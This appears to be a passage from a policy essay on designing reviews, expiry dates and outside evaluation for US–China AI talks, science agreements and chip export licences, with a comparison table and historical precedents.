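The most important detail of a review is what happens if nobody acts. China kept its trade status each year unless Congress passed a resolution, which the president could veto, so the annual review was less demanding than it looked. A president needs only 34 of 100 senators to sustain a veto. If the law had required Congress to approve each renewal, he would have needed a majority in both chambers. The 60 senators who tried and failed to override George H. W. Bush's veto in 1992 could then have blocked an unconditional renewal.

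The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block a chip licence by resolution, but the president could veto that resolution. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for half a century and has never stopped a sale that way. A stronger rule would let licensed chip sales continue only up to a yearly total that Congress had approved.

| | Expiry date | Certification | Automatic return of restrictions | Outside evaluation |
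|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks | For high-level meetings, but not for the incident channel | Weak | Unsuitable, since there are few restrictions to restore | Useful, though evaluators would see only the American side |
| Research agreements | Already in place | Possible for individual projects | Possible for access to shared data or equipment | Useful before each renewal |
| Chip licences | Useful | Weak if the department promoting sales signs | Useful for future shipments only | Essential for counting chips and checking their use |

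An expiry date would be a mistake for the incident channel, because the two governments would be least likely to renew it when relations were bad and they needed it most. A fixed annual meeting, like the one between the American and Soviet navies, forces officials to review the channel without putting it at risk. GAO could examine how American officials have used the channel and report in secret.

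The US–China science agreement shows that an expiry date can improve a policy, because the 2023 deadline gave critics a chance to demand changes before it was renewed. Before the agreement expires again in August 2029, an outside body such as the National Academies could report on which joint projects had any effect. The report would not cover research that universities do outside the agreement.

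Chip sales need the strictest review. If Washington licenses chips in batches, licensing should stop after each batch unless an outside evaluator finds that the batch has met its indicator. The drawback is that Beijing will offer less for chips that an American review might cut off.

Controls on chips should expire too, since companies and agencies also adapt to restrictions and come to depend on them. The Commerce Department could be required to justify each control again every two years, using an outside estimate of what Chinese factories can make. Renewal may still become automatic. In 2016 the US Senate voted 99 to 0 to extend the Iran Sanctions Act for ten years, less than a year after other sanctions on Iran were lifted under the nuclear agreement.
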